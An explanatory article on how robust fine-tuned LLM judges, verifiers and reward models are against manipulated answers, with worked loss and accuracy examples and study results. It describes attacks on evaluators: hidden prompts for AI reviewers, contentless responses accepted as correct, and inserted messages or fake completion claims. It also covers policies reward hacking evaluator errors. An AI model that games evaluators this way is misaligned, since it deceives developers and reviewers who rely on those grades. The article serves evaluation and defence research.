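# Are LLM Evaluators Fine-Tuned on Clean Answers Robust to Adversarial Answers, and Why Is This Usually Checked Only After Training?

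## What are a fine-tuned evaluator and an adversarial answer?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage one token, or word fragment, at a time. An evaluator, which most researchers call an "LLM judge", is a language model that scores, compares or accepts answers from people or other models. Developers use evaluators because human marking is slow and expensive, and older automatic measures mostly count words shared with a reference answer. Evaluators now rank models on leaderboards, filter training data, help review scientific papers and supply the reward when developers train other models.

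Many evaluators are fine-tuned, meaning that developers trained an existing model further on examples of grading. Those examples usually contain ordinary answers with labels that the developers trust. In use, the answers may come from a person who gains from a high grade or a training process that rewards one. An evaluator is robust if it still grades correctly in that setting, and developers usually check this only after training.

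### What goes in and what comes out

Suppose a question asks how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 12:15. One model answers that 9:40 to noon is 2 hours 20 minutes, and 15 more minutes make 2 hours 35 minutes. Another subtracts 9 from 12 and 15 from 40, and answers 3 hours 25 minutes. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluators by the kind of output they produce, and the two answers look different in each format.

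An evaluator that scores single answers takes the question and one answer and outputs a number, often from 1 to 10. It might give the right answer a 9 and the wrong one a 2.

A pairwise evaluator reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer, sometimes after writing an explanation. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, call this the dominant format. Some versions also allow a tie. Because the order of the answers can affect the verdict, careful testers run each pair in both orders.

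A verifier also receives a reference answer, here "2 hours 35 minutes", and outputs yes or no depending on whether the submitted answer matches it. *VerifyBench* (2025) treats this as binary classification and gives the verifier either the final answer alone, extracted from the response, or the whole response. With the whole response, the verifier can check the reasoning, but other text in the response can also influence its verdict. Safety classifiers also choose between two labels, but they classify whether a text is harmful and don't use a reference.

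A reward model outputs a single number with no fixed scale, which serves as the reward for training another model. In the usual design, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a small extra layer on top of a language model converts its internal state at the end of the answer into that number. Only the differences between these numbers matter, since adding 5 to all of them changes no preference. An evaluator that gives scores can also supply the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) average the scores from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the evaluator assigns to each, and use the result as the reward. For example, a 60% probability of an 8 and a 40% probability of a 9 give a reward of 8.4.

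### How developers fine-tune an evaluator

Singh and colleagues sample several answers to each question from one model, check each against the known solution, and pair a right answer with a wrong one. The two train answers would make such a pair, with the label "the first is better".

Many questions have no known solution, so their labels come from people or from a stronger "teacher" model. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to score about 164,000 training examples. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 160,000 examples for a verifier, each with a question, a reference, an answer and a YES or NO from the teacher Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In their tests, that teacher was among the models that accepted answers without content. The labels can therefore be trusted only for the kinds of answer the teacher marks well.

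Training then adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model's output disagrees with the label. For scores and yes-or-no verdicts this is usually the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label:

loss = −ln P(correct label)

Suppose a verifier is given the wrong train answer and assigns NO a probability of 0.30. The loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.20. If training raises that probability to 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.05.

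Reward models mostly learn from pairs instead. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, turns the gap between two rewards into the probability that the first answer is the better one. With r for the reward and σ for the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the loss on a pair is:

loss = −ln σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer))

If an untrained reward model gives the right train answer 0.3 and the wrong one 0.5, the gap is −0.2 and the loss is about 0.80. If the rewards are instead 1.8 and −0.4, the gap is 2.2 and the loss is about 0.11. Training raises the right answer's reward relative to the wrong one's, using whatever feature of the text makes that easiest.

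Training methods vary widely. *MENLO* (2025), a project on judging how native-like a text sounds in 47 languages, trained evaluators on each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes training on a written rationale followed by a verdict. The training data use the small model's own rationale if it led to the correct verdict, and a teacher model's rationale otherwise. Evaluators that reason at length before the verdict often also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the outputs that received higher rewards. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this the dominant way to train pairwise evaluators, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches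 the label and 0 otherwise.

All these recipes sum the loss over the examples in the training set, so a kind of answer that never appears there has no effect on it. The examples that do appear are also ambiguous because, as *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* points out, answers with different labels differ in many ways at once. The correct answer to the train problem gives the right time, but it also shows its steps in order. An evaluator that learned to reward visible steps would fit this example as well as one that learned to check the arithmetic.

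### Clean answers, adversarial answers and where they come from

A clean answer is written to respond to the question, without trying to influence the evaluator. Both train answers are clean, including the wrong one. An adversarial (or manipulated) answer has form or content that raises its grade without improving its quality. The wrong train answer would become adversarial if its writer added a note to the evaluator, or an opening that announces a careful solution without giving one.

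What counts as quality depends on the criterion. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a change in register. A more formal tone should matter to an evaluator judging tone, but not to one checking whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. The size of an edit also doesn't determine whether the correct verdict changes, since changing two words can alter it and rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it the same.

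The most familiar source of manipulation is an author who edits a submission. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) define such an author as someone who controls the submitted text but cannot change the evaluator's instructions or parameters, or see rival answers. Encryption and digital signatures don't help, because the text comes from the person entitled to submit it. Such manipulation has occurred in peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 manuscripts on a preprint server with concealed instructions to AI reviewers, and at that time found none in published, peer-reviewed papers. In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a paper that contained such instructions, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

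Changes of style are harder to rule out, since each one looks harmless and may be meant only to improve the prose. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) revised how papers presented their work but kept the experiments, figures, equations and results fixed. The AI reviewers' scores rose. Yang and colleagues accept that a reviewer may give credit for clearer writing, but they object to a higher estimate of the science when the science is the same. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports that rephrasing the abstract alone also raised scores. Yang and colleagues used a program to search for the revisions that worked best, so their experiments show how style can affect scores when it is optimized to raise them, but are weaker evidence of how often innocent editing has this effect. Their reviewers were also general-purpose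 models working from conference guidelines, not fine-tuned evaluators.

An adversarial answer can also arise without anyone trying to cheat. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, learns to produce whatever earns reward. If the evaluator makes errors, the policy can earn reward by exploiting them instead of by giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens with no reasoning, and the evaluator, a general-purpose model, kept accepting them. Liu and colleagues saw policies exploit fine-tuned evaluators too.

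These sources involve very different amounts of trial and error. Yang and colleagues' search ran for at most eight rounds per paper, while Liu and colleagues trained policies for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, or more than a million graded answers. An error too rare for an author to find by chance is much more likely to turn up during training that long.

### Accuracy, consistency and robustness

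An evaluator can be accurate, consistent or robust without having the other two properties, though people often use all three words loosely to mean that it works. Accuracy is the share of clean answers that get the correct verdict. Consistency means giving the same verdict when only irrelevant features of the input change. Robustness here means giving the correct verdict on manipulated answers. The table shows how three invented verifiers mark the train answers.

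| | Right answer | Right answer, new layout | Wrong answer | Wrong answer, new layout | Wrong answer, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | YES | YES | NO | NO | NO |
| Verifier P | YES | YES | NO | NO | YES |
| Verifier Q | YES | NO | NO | NO | NO |
| Verifier R | YES | YES | YES | YES | YES |

Verifier P has perfect accuracy and consistency on the four clean answers, but the manipulation still causes it to give a wrong verdict. Verifier Q resists the manipulation but changes its verdict on the right answer when the layout changes. Verifier R outputs YES for everything, so it is perfectly consistent but accepts every wrong answer. It would pass a test that checked only whether the manipulation changed the verdict.

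Verifier R is an exaggerated example, but milder versions exist. Chen and colleagues tested seven evaluators that checked whether scientific claims overreached. The verdict stayed the same about 94% of the time after edits that should not affect it, but changed only about 32% of the time after edits that human annotators had confirmed should change it.

Repeating a test can mislead in the same way. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, note that an evaluator that always picks the answer shown first would agree with itself perfectly from run to run. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), one small evaluator gave identical scores on repeated runs for 97.3% of answers and another for 92.3%, but the more consistent one agreed less with human ratings.

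Related evidence comes from models that answer questions instead of marking answers. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) asked two leading models finance questions in several equivalent wordings. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) were highly consistent across the wordings, so a consistency check would have approved them. Consistency was still informative, since inconsistent answers were wrong far more often.

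### Measuring failure

The false positive rate is the share of wrong or empty answers that the evaluator accepts as correct. Suppose an evaluator grades 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and accepts 780 of the right and 30 of the wrong. Its false positive rate is 30/200, or 15%, but its accuracy is still (780 + 170)/1,000, or 95%. Zhao and colleagues simplified the measurement by submitting responses with no content, so every YES was a false positive.

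The attack success rate is the share of manipulated answers that get the grade or verdict they were made to get. Papers disagree on what counts. For Yang and colleagues an attack succeeds if the paper's score rises by at least one point. Li and colleagues first subtract any real improvement. The correction matters because manipulation often involves rewriting, and rewriting can make an answer better: a translation that gains two points because its grammar is now right has fooled nobody. For each answer they compute:

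corrected rise = 0.1 × (score after − score before) − (quality after − quality before)

The factor 0.1 brings a ten-point score onto the same 0-to-1 scale as the quality measure. An attack on a single answer succeeds if the result is above zero. Here are four invented answers:

| Answer | Score before → after | Quality before → after | Corrected rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 → 8 | 0.30 → 0.30 | +0.50 |
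| 2 | 4 → 6 | 0.40 → 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 5 → 5 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 6 → 6 | 0.60 → 0.50 | +0.10 |

Li and colleagues' rule counts answers 1 and 4, so the attack success rate is 2/4, or 50%. The one-point rule also gives 50%, but it counts answers 1 and 2. Answer 2 deserved its higher score, whereas the evaluator did not lower answer 4's score even though the answer got worse. Two papers can therefore report the same rate for different failures.

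To test evaluators that compare two answers, Li and colleagues pair a deliberately poor answer with a good reference, present them in both orders, and count how often the evaluator fails to choose the reference. An evaluator that always picked the first answer would fail 50% of the time without any manipulation, so the failure rate needs a baseline from the same pairs before manipulation.

The correction is also only as accurate as the measure of quality it uses. For code, Li and colleagues used CodeBLEU, an automatic comparison with a reference program, and checked it against human auditors. When a change had severely damaged the code, CodeBLEU matched the auditors on the direction of the change in quality in 38 of 42 cases. When the working code was untouched, as is typical when a manipulation only adds text, it matched them in 87 of 113. Where no reliable measure existed, Li and colleagues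 treated quality as unchanged, so any rise in the score counted as manipulation.

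## Why can high agreement on clean answers hide weakness?

Accuracy is an average, so an evaluator can fail almost completely on one kind of answer and still score well if that kind is rare in the test. Suppose a verifier marks 95% of clean answers correctly but accepts 90% of one kind of empty answer. In a test of 10,000 answers where 1% are of that kind, it marks 9,405 of the 9,900 clean answers and 10 of the 100 empty ones correctly. Its overall accuracy is 94.15%, only 0.85 points lower than on clean answers alone. A drop that small is easy to miss because the standard error of a measured accuracy of 95% is about 0.7 points on a test of 1,000 answers.

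Now suppose a developer uses the verifier's verdicts to reward a policy. A policy that always gives the empty answer earns the reward 90% of the time. If the verifier's 5% error rate is the same for right and wrong answers, a policy that tries every question and solves 60% of them earns the reward only 59% of the time (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4). It would have to solve more than 94% of the questions to match the policy that gives empty answers. Every row below uses the same verifier with a different mix of answers.

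| Share of empty answers | Verifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 1% | 94.15% |
| 10% | 86.5% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 100% | 10% |

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let x be everything the evaluator reads, y the correct verdict, f the evaluator and ℓ the loss on one example. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the expected loss over a distribution D of clean examples:

L_clean(f) = E over (x, y) from D of [ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

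To measure robustness, take a set M of manipulations, including the option of leaving the answer alone. Write m(x) for the input after manipulation m, and y_m for the verdict that is correct afterwards. The worst-case loss uses whichever manipulation does the most damage to each example:

L_worst(f) = E over (x, y) from D of [ max over m in M of ℓ(f(m(x)), y_m) ]

If each wrong verdict counts as a loss of 1 and each correct one as 0, the verifier above has a clean loss (L_clean) of 0.05. If M contains only "leave the answer alone" and "replace it with the empty answer", the verifier's worst-case loss (L_worst) is between 0.90 and 0.95. L_worst can never be lower than L_clean, but a low L_clean does not limit how high L_worst can be. If D contains no empty answers, an evaluator's verdicts on them do not affect L_clean. Developers can also train on an approximation of L_worst, which does depend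 on those verdicts.

An evaluator's behaviour on such inputs depends on the base model and on how well or badly its training generalizes, so it isn't random. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives a deliberately constructed example of bad generalization, using a general language model instead of an evaluator. The experimenters first taught the model two behaviours tied to different labels on the same questions, then used reinforcement learning on questions with one label. Accuracy with that label rose from 46% to 92%, while accuracy with the other fell from 44% to zero.

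When the troublesome answers are rare in training but not absent, theory gives a limited guarantee. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove the following bound for rewards between 0 and 1:

average reward error on the policy's answers ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training data)

The coefficient C measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the training data. Each answer has a ratio, which is its probability under the policy divided by its probability in the training data. C is the square root of the average squared ratio over the training data. If empty answers are 1% of that data and the policy gives only empty answers, the ratio is 100 for 1% of the data and 0 for the rest. The average square is 0.01 × 100² = 100, so C is 10.

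With the example's overall error rate of 5.85%, the bound is 10 × √0.0585, or about 2.4. Errors on this scale can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible error. A bound of 0.10 would require a verifier that makes only one mistake in 10,000 training examples. If the training data contain no empty answers, the ratio is infinite and the bound doesn't apply.

A useless bound doesn't mean that the evaluator will fail. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small policy for 100 steps, using an evaluator's estimates of the probability that each answer was correct as the reward. The policy's accuracy on a maths benchmark rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about as much as when they used the answer key instead, and they saw no sign of reward hacking. However, the evaluator came from their own company, and the run covered only 25,600 answers. On a harder set of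 problems, the evaluator gave the policy's answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were.

### Edits that should and should not change the grade

The correct verdict y_m depends on how the manipulation changes the answer. Many edits should leave the grade unchanged. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes a test that attributes answers to a human, an expert or an LLM, or dates them to 1950 or 2025, and argues that none of this information should affect the verdict. Similarly, a wrong answer stays wrong when someone adds a note to the evaluator. In these cases y_m equals y, so a tester can reuse the original label.

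Other edits should lower the grade. If someone deletes the working and the result from the right answer to the train problem, or changes 2 hours 35 minutes to 3 hours 25 minutes, the correct verdict becomes NO. The tester needs to relabel the answer, and an evaluator that still returns YES is wrong.

Testers should report results for edits that should leave the grade unchanged separately from results for edits that should lower it. An evaluator that accepts everything, like Verifier R, passes every test of the first kind, and one that rejects anything unusual passes tests of the second. Mixing up the labels is also dangerous in training, because an evaluator learns to accept empty answers if a developer deletes the content of a right answer but keeps the label YES.

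### A verdict as a gap between two scores

Why would an empty or wrong answer get a YES in the first place? A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. For an evaluator that answers immediately, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) computes the probability of YES as the share of probability on "yes" tokens out of the total on "yes" and "no" tokens. With one token for each verdict, this becomes:

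P(YES) = σ(score of YES − score of NO)

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry loss. The verdict is YES when the gap is above zero, so any feature of the text that increases the gap makes a YES more likely, even if it has nothing to do with correctness.

Suppose c is 1 if an answer's final result is right and 0 otherwise, and s is 1 if the answer shows neat steps and 0 otherwise. One hypothetical verifier has a gap of 6c − 3, so it uses only the result. Another has a gap of 2c + 4s − 3, so it relies mostly on the steps.

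| Answer | Correct verdict | Gap using the result | Gap using mostly steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with steps | YES | +3 | +3 |
| Wrong, without steps | NO | −3 | −3 |
| Wrong, with steps | NO | −3 | +1 |
| Right, without steps | YES | +3 | −1 |

If the training data contain only the answers in the first two rows, both verifiers have a loss of about 0.05 on every example, so L_clean does not distinguish them. But on a wrong answer with neat steps, the second verifier gives YES a probability of 73%. Real training data do include some wrong answers with neat steps, which increase the loss from using the shortcut, but only in proportion to how often they appear.

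Experiments inside real models support this. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports that moving a model's internal state along one direction raised the gap between "correct" and "incorrect" by 2.39 per unit when the options were Yes and No. Moving one unit would take a wrong answer with a gap of −1 from a 27% probability of YES to 80%.

Length can have a similar effect. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, found a direction for length in the internal state of each evaluator they examined, and removing it changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. Pushing the internal state along the directions for length and position flipped about 67% of verdicts, so these features help cause the verdicts.

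The score gap is less informative when an evaluator writes its reasoning before its verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found in one such case that the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 by the time the evaluator wrote it, because the reasoning had already determined it. A misleading feature would have to influence the reasoning to change the verdict.

Forcing an immediate verdict can also distort a test. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied 924 pairs of answers for which an evaluator did not begin its response with a verdict. Swapping the two answers flipped 89.7% of the verdicts when the researchers took them from the first token's scores, but 47.5% when they let the evaluator finish its response.

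### When looks and quality come apart

Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested cases where the shortcut stops working. They ran 50 open models as pairwise evaluators on LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial part pairs a correct answer with a worse one that looks better. On the easy part, the median evaluator agreed with the human labels 89% of the time. On the adversarial part, average agreement was 45.6%, which is below chance, even after averaging over both answer orders.

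The models often had the information they needed. A small classifier trained on their internal states reached 84.6% on the adversarial part. Some of that score came from length, since always choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9%. But the classifier still reached 68.6% after Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features.

An evaluator can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and an accuracy test still counts that verdict as correct. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user upset about a failed presentation. The evaluator correctly preferred the more sympathetic reply, but gave the bulleted list as its reason. To measure how often correct verdicts had unsound explanations, they had a stronger model compare evaluators' explanations with reference explanations. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had nearly equal accuracy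 on one benchmark (74.1% and 74.7%), but the explanations were unsound for 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59.0% of RRM-32B's. Policies trained on the two evaluators later differed sharply in quality.

Lai and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B with a reward for correct verdicts only. On the same benchmark, its agreement with trusted labels rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of unsound explanations among its correct verdicts also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. An 8-billion-parameter version changed little, so this doesn't always happen. A written explanation may also differ from what actually produced the verdict.

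### Newer answers and unseen questions

Clean answers also change over time, as new models replace the ones that wrote the training data. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of this change in their "shelf life" study (ICLR 2026). They fine-tuned three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, as pairwise evaluators. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the evaluator to reproduce GPT-4o judgments that reached the right verdict. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it to make a correct judgment more likely relative to an incorrect one. A third method combined the two losses.

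The answers came from two groups of models. The older, weaker group solved 17–26% of olympiad-style maths problems, and the newer, stronger group solved 42–50%. Both answers in each pair came from the same model, so the evaluator couldn't find the right one by recognising a better model's style. A verdict counted as correct only if the evaluator chose the right answer with the two answers in either order, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. Singh and colleagues repeated the work with two of the base models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

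| Change | Maths, in points | MMLU-Pro, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Test an evaluator trained on older answers on newer ones | −0.9 to −6.2 | −0.1 to −1.8 |
| Train on newer answers before testing on newer answers | +0.3 to +7.6 | +1.3 to +4.4 |
| Test on unseen questions instead of training questions | +0.6 to −10.2 | −1.2 to −4.5 |

Fine-tuning does not explain all of the drop on newer maths answers. Before fine-tuning, the base models also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the newer answers, so they were probably harder to judge. The gain from retraining is better evidence, because the test answers stay the same and only the training data change.

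The trained evaluators scored lower on unseen maths questions than on those used in training. Most of the drop must come from training, because the untrained base models differed by less than 2 points between the two sets. Mistral-24B, trained on newer answers with both losses, scored 81.3% on fresh answers to its training questions and 71.1% on answers to unseen ones. Most of what it learned still carried over, since it had scored 38.0% on the unseen questions before training.

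These answers differed from the training data, but they weren't chosen to fool the evaluator. An author or a policy seeking a high grade would keep the answers that get one, so the study can't give an attack success rate. It does show that accuracy on clean answers depends partly on how closely they resemble the training data, which a test set made in the same way as the training set will not reveal.

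### Do fine-tuned evaluators become narrow classifiers?

In an earlier paper, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) claimed that fine-tuning itself turns a language model into a "task-specific classifier", which fits one dataset and format and loses its general abilities. They tested four evaluators, JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus, on one another's tests. Prometheus had learned to score single answers, and on its own test its scores correlated more closely with the reference scores (0.86) than GPT-4's did (0.74). When it had to choose between two answers on JudgeLM's test, its accuracy was 24.6%. Scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores raised that to 54.2%, so the format caused part of the failure.

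Huang and colleagues also trained DeBERTa, a classifier about 20 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter model, on the same data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, while JudgeLM scored 82.4%. It did much worse on Auto-J's test, possibly because many of its texts were too long for DeBERTa. On the adversarial parts of LLMBar, the four fine-tuned evaluators scored between 16.5% and 46.8%, while GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%.

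The DeBERTa result shows that a model can score high on such a test without much general ability. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning destroyed that ability, because GPT-4 was already a much stronger model. Mukherjee and Sitaram's result also suggests that a preference for better-looking answers is common among open models.

Later work supports parts of the argument. *JudgePanel* (2026) reports that specialised evaluators, including some with 70 billion parameters, do not consistently beat general models across four benchmarks. When Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter model on 3,349 human labels, it mainly learned to answer in the required format, and its accuracy on a safety benchmark fell from 71.6% to 56.9%. They used a standard training recipe without tuning it, so more careful training might have avoided this drop.

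The narrowness may depend on how developers train the evaluator. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), evaluators learned to give yes-or-no verdicts on single images and then had to compare two images. The supervised evaluator struggled with the new format, while an evaluator trained by reinforcement learning to reason first adapted well. In *JudgePanel*, though, evaluators trained only by reinforcement learning were less accurate overall than supervised ones of similar size.

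## How often are evaluators trained on clean answers fooled?

Reported rates range from about 1% to more than 90%, depending on the evaluator, the manipulation and the definition of success. Zhao and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison by testing both a fine-tuned verifier and the general-purpose model it was fine-tuned from.

### Ten answers with no content

The test uses ten responses that contain no solution. Four consist of a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The other six are short phrases that normally introduce a solution, three in English and three in other languages. Each verifier received a question, the correct reference answer and one of the ten responses. The test covered all 18,252 questions in five test sets. Multi-subject RLVR and NaturalReasoning cover general subjects, while GSM8K (primary-school arithmetic), MATH (secondary-school problems) and AIME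 (an American contest for strong students) cover mathematics.

Su and colleagues trained the fine-tuned verifier, Multi-sub, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 160,000 ordinary examples described earlier. Its false positive rate averaged 1.1%, and its highest rate for any one response on any one test set was 11.5%. Before fine-tuning, the same model averaged 12.6%, with a worst case of 31.0%. The average was more than ten times lower after fine-tuning, but the worst case was only about three times lower.

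The table compares these results with those of the other verifiers and gives each verifier's accuracy on VerifyBench, which contains ordinary answers with human-checked labels.

| Verifier | Fine-tuned to verify | Accuracy on clean answers | Average false positive rate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sub | Yes | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| General-Verifier | Yes | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
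| Omni-Judge | Yes | 80.2% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | No | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 80.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | No | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | No | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| o1 | No | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |

The general-purpose models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so these figures don't describe the best models now available. They do show that accuracy on clean answers is a poor predictor of robustness to adversarial ones. Multi-sub and Qwen2.5-72B score within a point of each other on VerifyBench, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted responses without content about 60 times as often. Multi-sub did not pick up this weakness from its teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, probably because few of the training answers would have exposed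 it.

Nearly all of Multi-sub's false positives came from NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions whose reference answers are often long. Its false positive rate averaged 5.2% there and 0.1% or less on each of the other four sets. Before fine-tuning, the base model averaged 15.2% on NaturalReasoning, about three times as high.

General-Verifier's errors are concentrated in two of the ten responses, which it accepted about 45% of the time, averaged over the test sets. On AIME, it accepted one of them 87% of the time. It accepted the other eight about 0.9% of the time. Its overall average is lower than that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but that average greatly understates how often an author or a policy would succeed after finding one of those two responses.

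Robustness did not increase steadily with model size. Among the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest false positive rate, but its verdicts agreed with human ones barely more often than expected by chance. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of the submitted one. An empty submission would then get a YES whenever the model's own solution was right.

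### Fine-tuning or the prompt?

Multi-sub and its base model differed in their prompts as well as their training. The general-purpose models all received the same prompt, while each fine-tuned verifier received the prompt its developers had designed for it. Multi-sub's prompt and the shared one both include an instruction to answer NO when a solution is unclear or incomplete, but their wording differs elsewhere.

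The prompt can greatly affect how often an evaluator is fooled. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the shared prompt and left only the response and the reference, the base model's average false positive rate fell from 12.6% to 1.9%, close to Multi-sub's, without any training. Qwen2.5-72B's average fell from 66.8% to 11.6%, although it still accepted half of the contentless responses on NaturalReasoning. Some of the gap between Multi-sub and its base model could therefore come from the prompt, and running the base model with Multi-sub's prompt would show how much. Leaving out the question isn't always practical, since a verifier may need it to tell whether two open-ended answers mean the same thing.

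Asking for reasoning before the verdict also changed the rates, but not always in the same direction. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%, while Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 66.8% to 50.9%. Llama 3 8B accepted fewer contentless responses on all five test sets, and Llama 3 70B did so on four.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning, with discriminative ones, which output a verdict directly. Meaningless responses, such as empty characters and garbled text, easily fooled every generative verifier tested, whether or not it had been fine-tuned for verification. The discriminative verifiers were notably more robust. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the highest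 rate at which these responses fooled a verifier in that experiment was 77.9%.

The same experiment is the best evidence that fine-tuning on clean answers can improve a verifier without making it robust. Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on verification examples and tested it on mathematical answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Its recall, the share of correct answers it accepted, rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, rose from 68% to 73%. Meaningless responses still fooled it. General-Verifier had the highest recall on this test, at 86%, yet it accepted one contentless response 87% of the time on AIME.

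This may help explain why Multi-sub did so well. Multi-sub outputs only YES or NO, while General-Verifier reasons step by step and Omni-Judge writes a short report. The results for these three fine-tuned verifiers are therefore consistent with a difference between direct verdicts and written reasoning, but three is a small number, and the Llama results go the other way.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, uses Zhao and colleagues' work to draw a more favourable conclusion, that task-specific fine-tuned verifiers are substantially more robust than general-purpose models. Its evidence is Master-RM, a verifier that Zhao and colleagues deliberately hardened, so the conclusion doesn't extend to verifiers trained only on clean answers.

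An evaluator can also achieve a low false positive rate by rejecting too many correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Multi-sub matched human verdicts on ordinary answers about as well as GPT-4o did, so its resistance did not come from rejecting too much.

### Fifteen manipulations and ten evaluators

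Responses without content are about the crudest manipulation possible. Li and colleagues tested a wider range with RobustJudge, their framework for attacking evaluators automatically. It covers eight tasks: translating text, summarising text, translating code, summarising code, writing code, logical reasoning, mathematics and recall of professional knowledge. For each of the 2,088 items, a small model wrote a deliberately poor answer, and people checked that it had the intended defects. An attack then modified this answer, and the evaluator either scored the result or compared it with a good reference answer.

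Eight of the 15 attacks are fixed and need no feedback from the evaluator. Most insert a message to the evaluator, a false indication that the task is already complete, or an imitation of the evaluator's reasoning. One removes the answer, and another repeats it many times. The other seven use a program to search for changes that raise the grade. Some try variants and read the scores, while others use the internals of a substitute model.

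The strongest attack combined several of the fixed manipulations. In a translation test with four evaluators, it reached a success rate of 94.55% when the evaluators scored single answers. When they compared two answers, they failed to choose the good reference 51.06% of the time. None of the search programs did as well, although Li and colleagues limited how long each could run. An attacker could therefore have raised a score from these evaluators without access to the model or much computing power.

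A separate comparison tested ten evaluators against seven attacks. The table gives the average attack success rate and the average rise in score beyond any real improvement, converted to points on a ten-point scale.

| Evaluator or group | Mean attack success rate | Mean corrected rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 75.63% | 1.3 |
| Models fine-tuned for judging | 75.50% | 2.8 |
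| JudgeLM-7B (fine-tuned) | 76.67% | 2.5 |
| JudgeLM-13B (fine-tuned) | 62.26% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 71.26% | Below 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 82.82% | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.10% | 2.6 |

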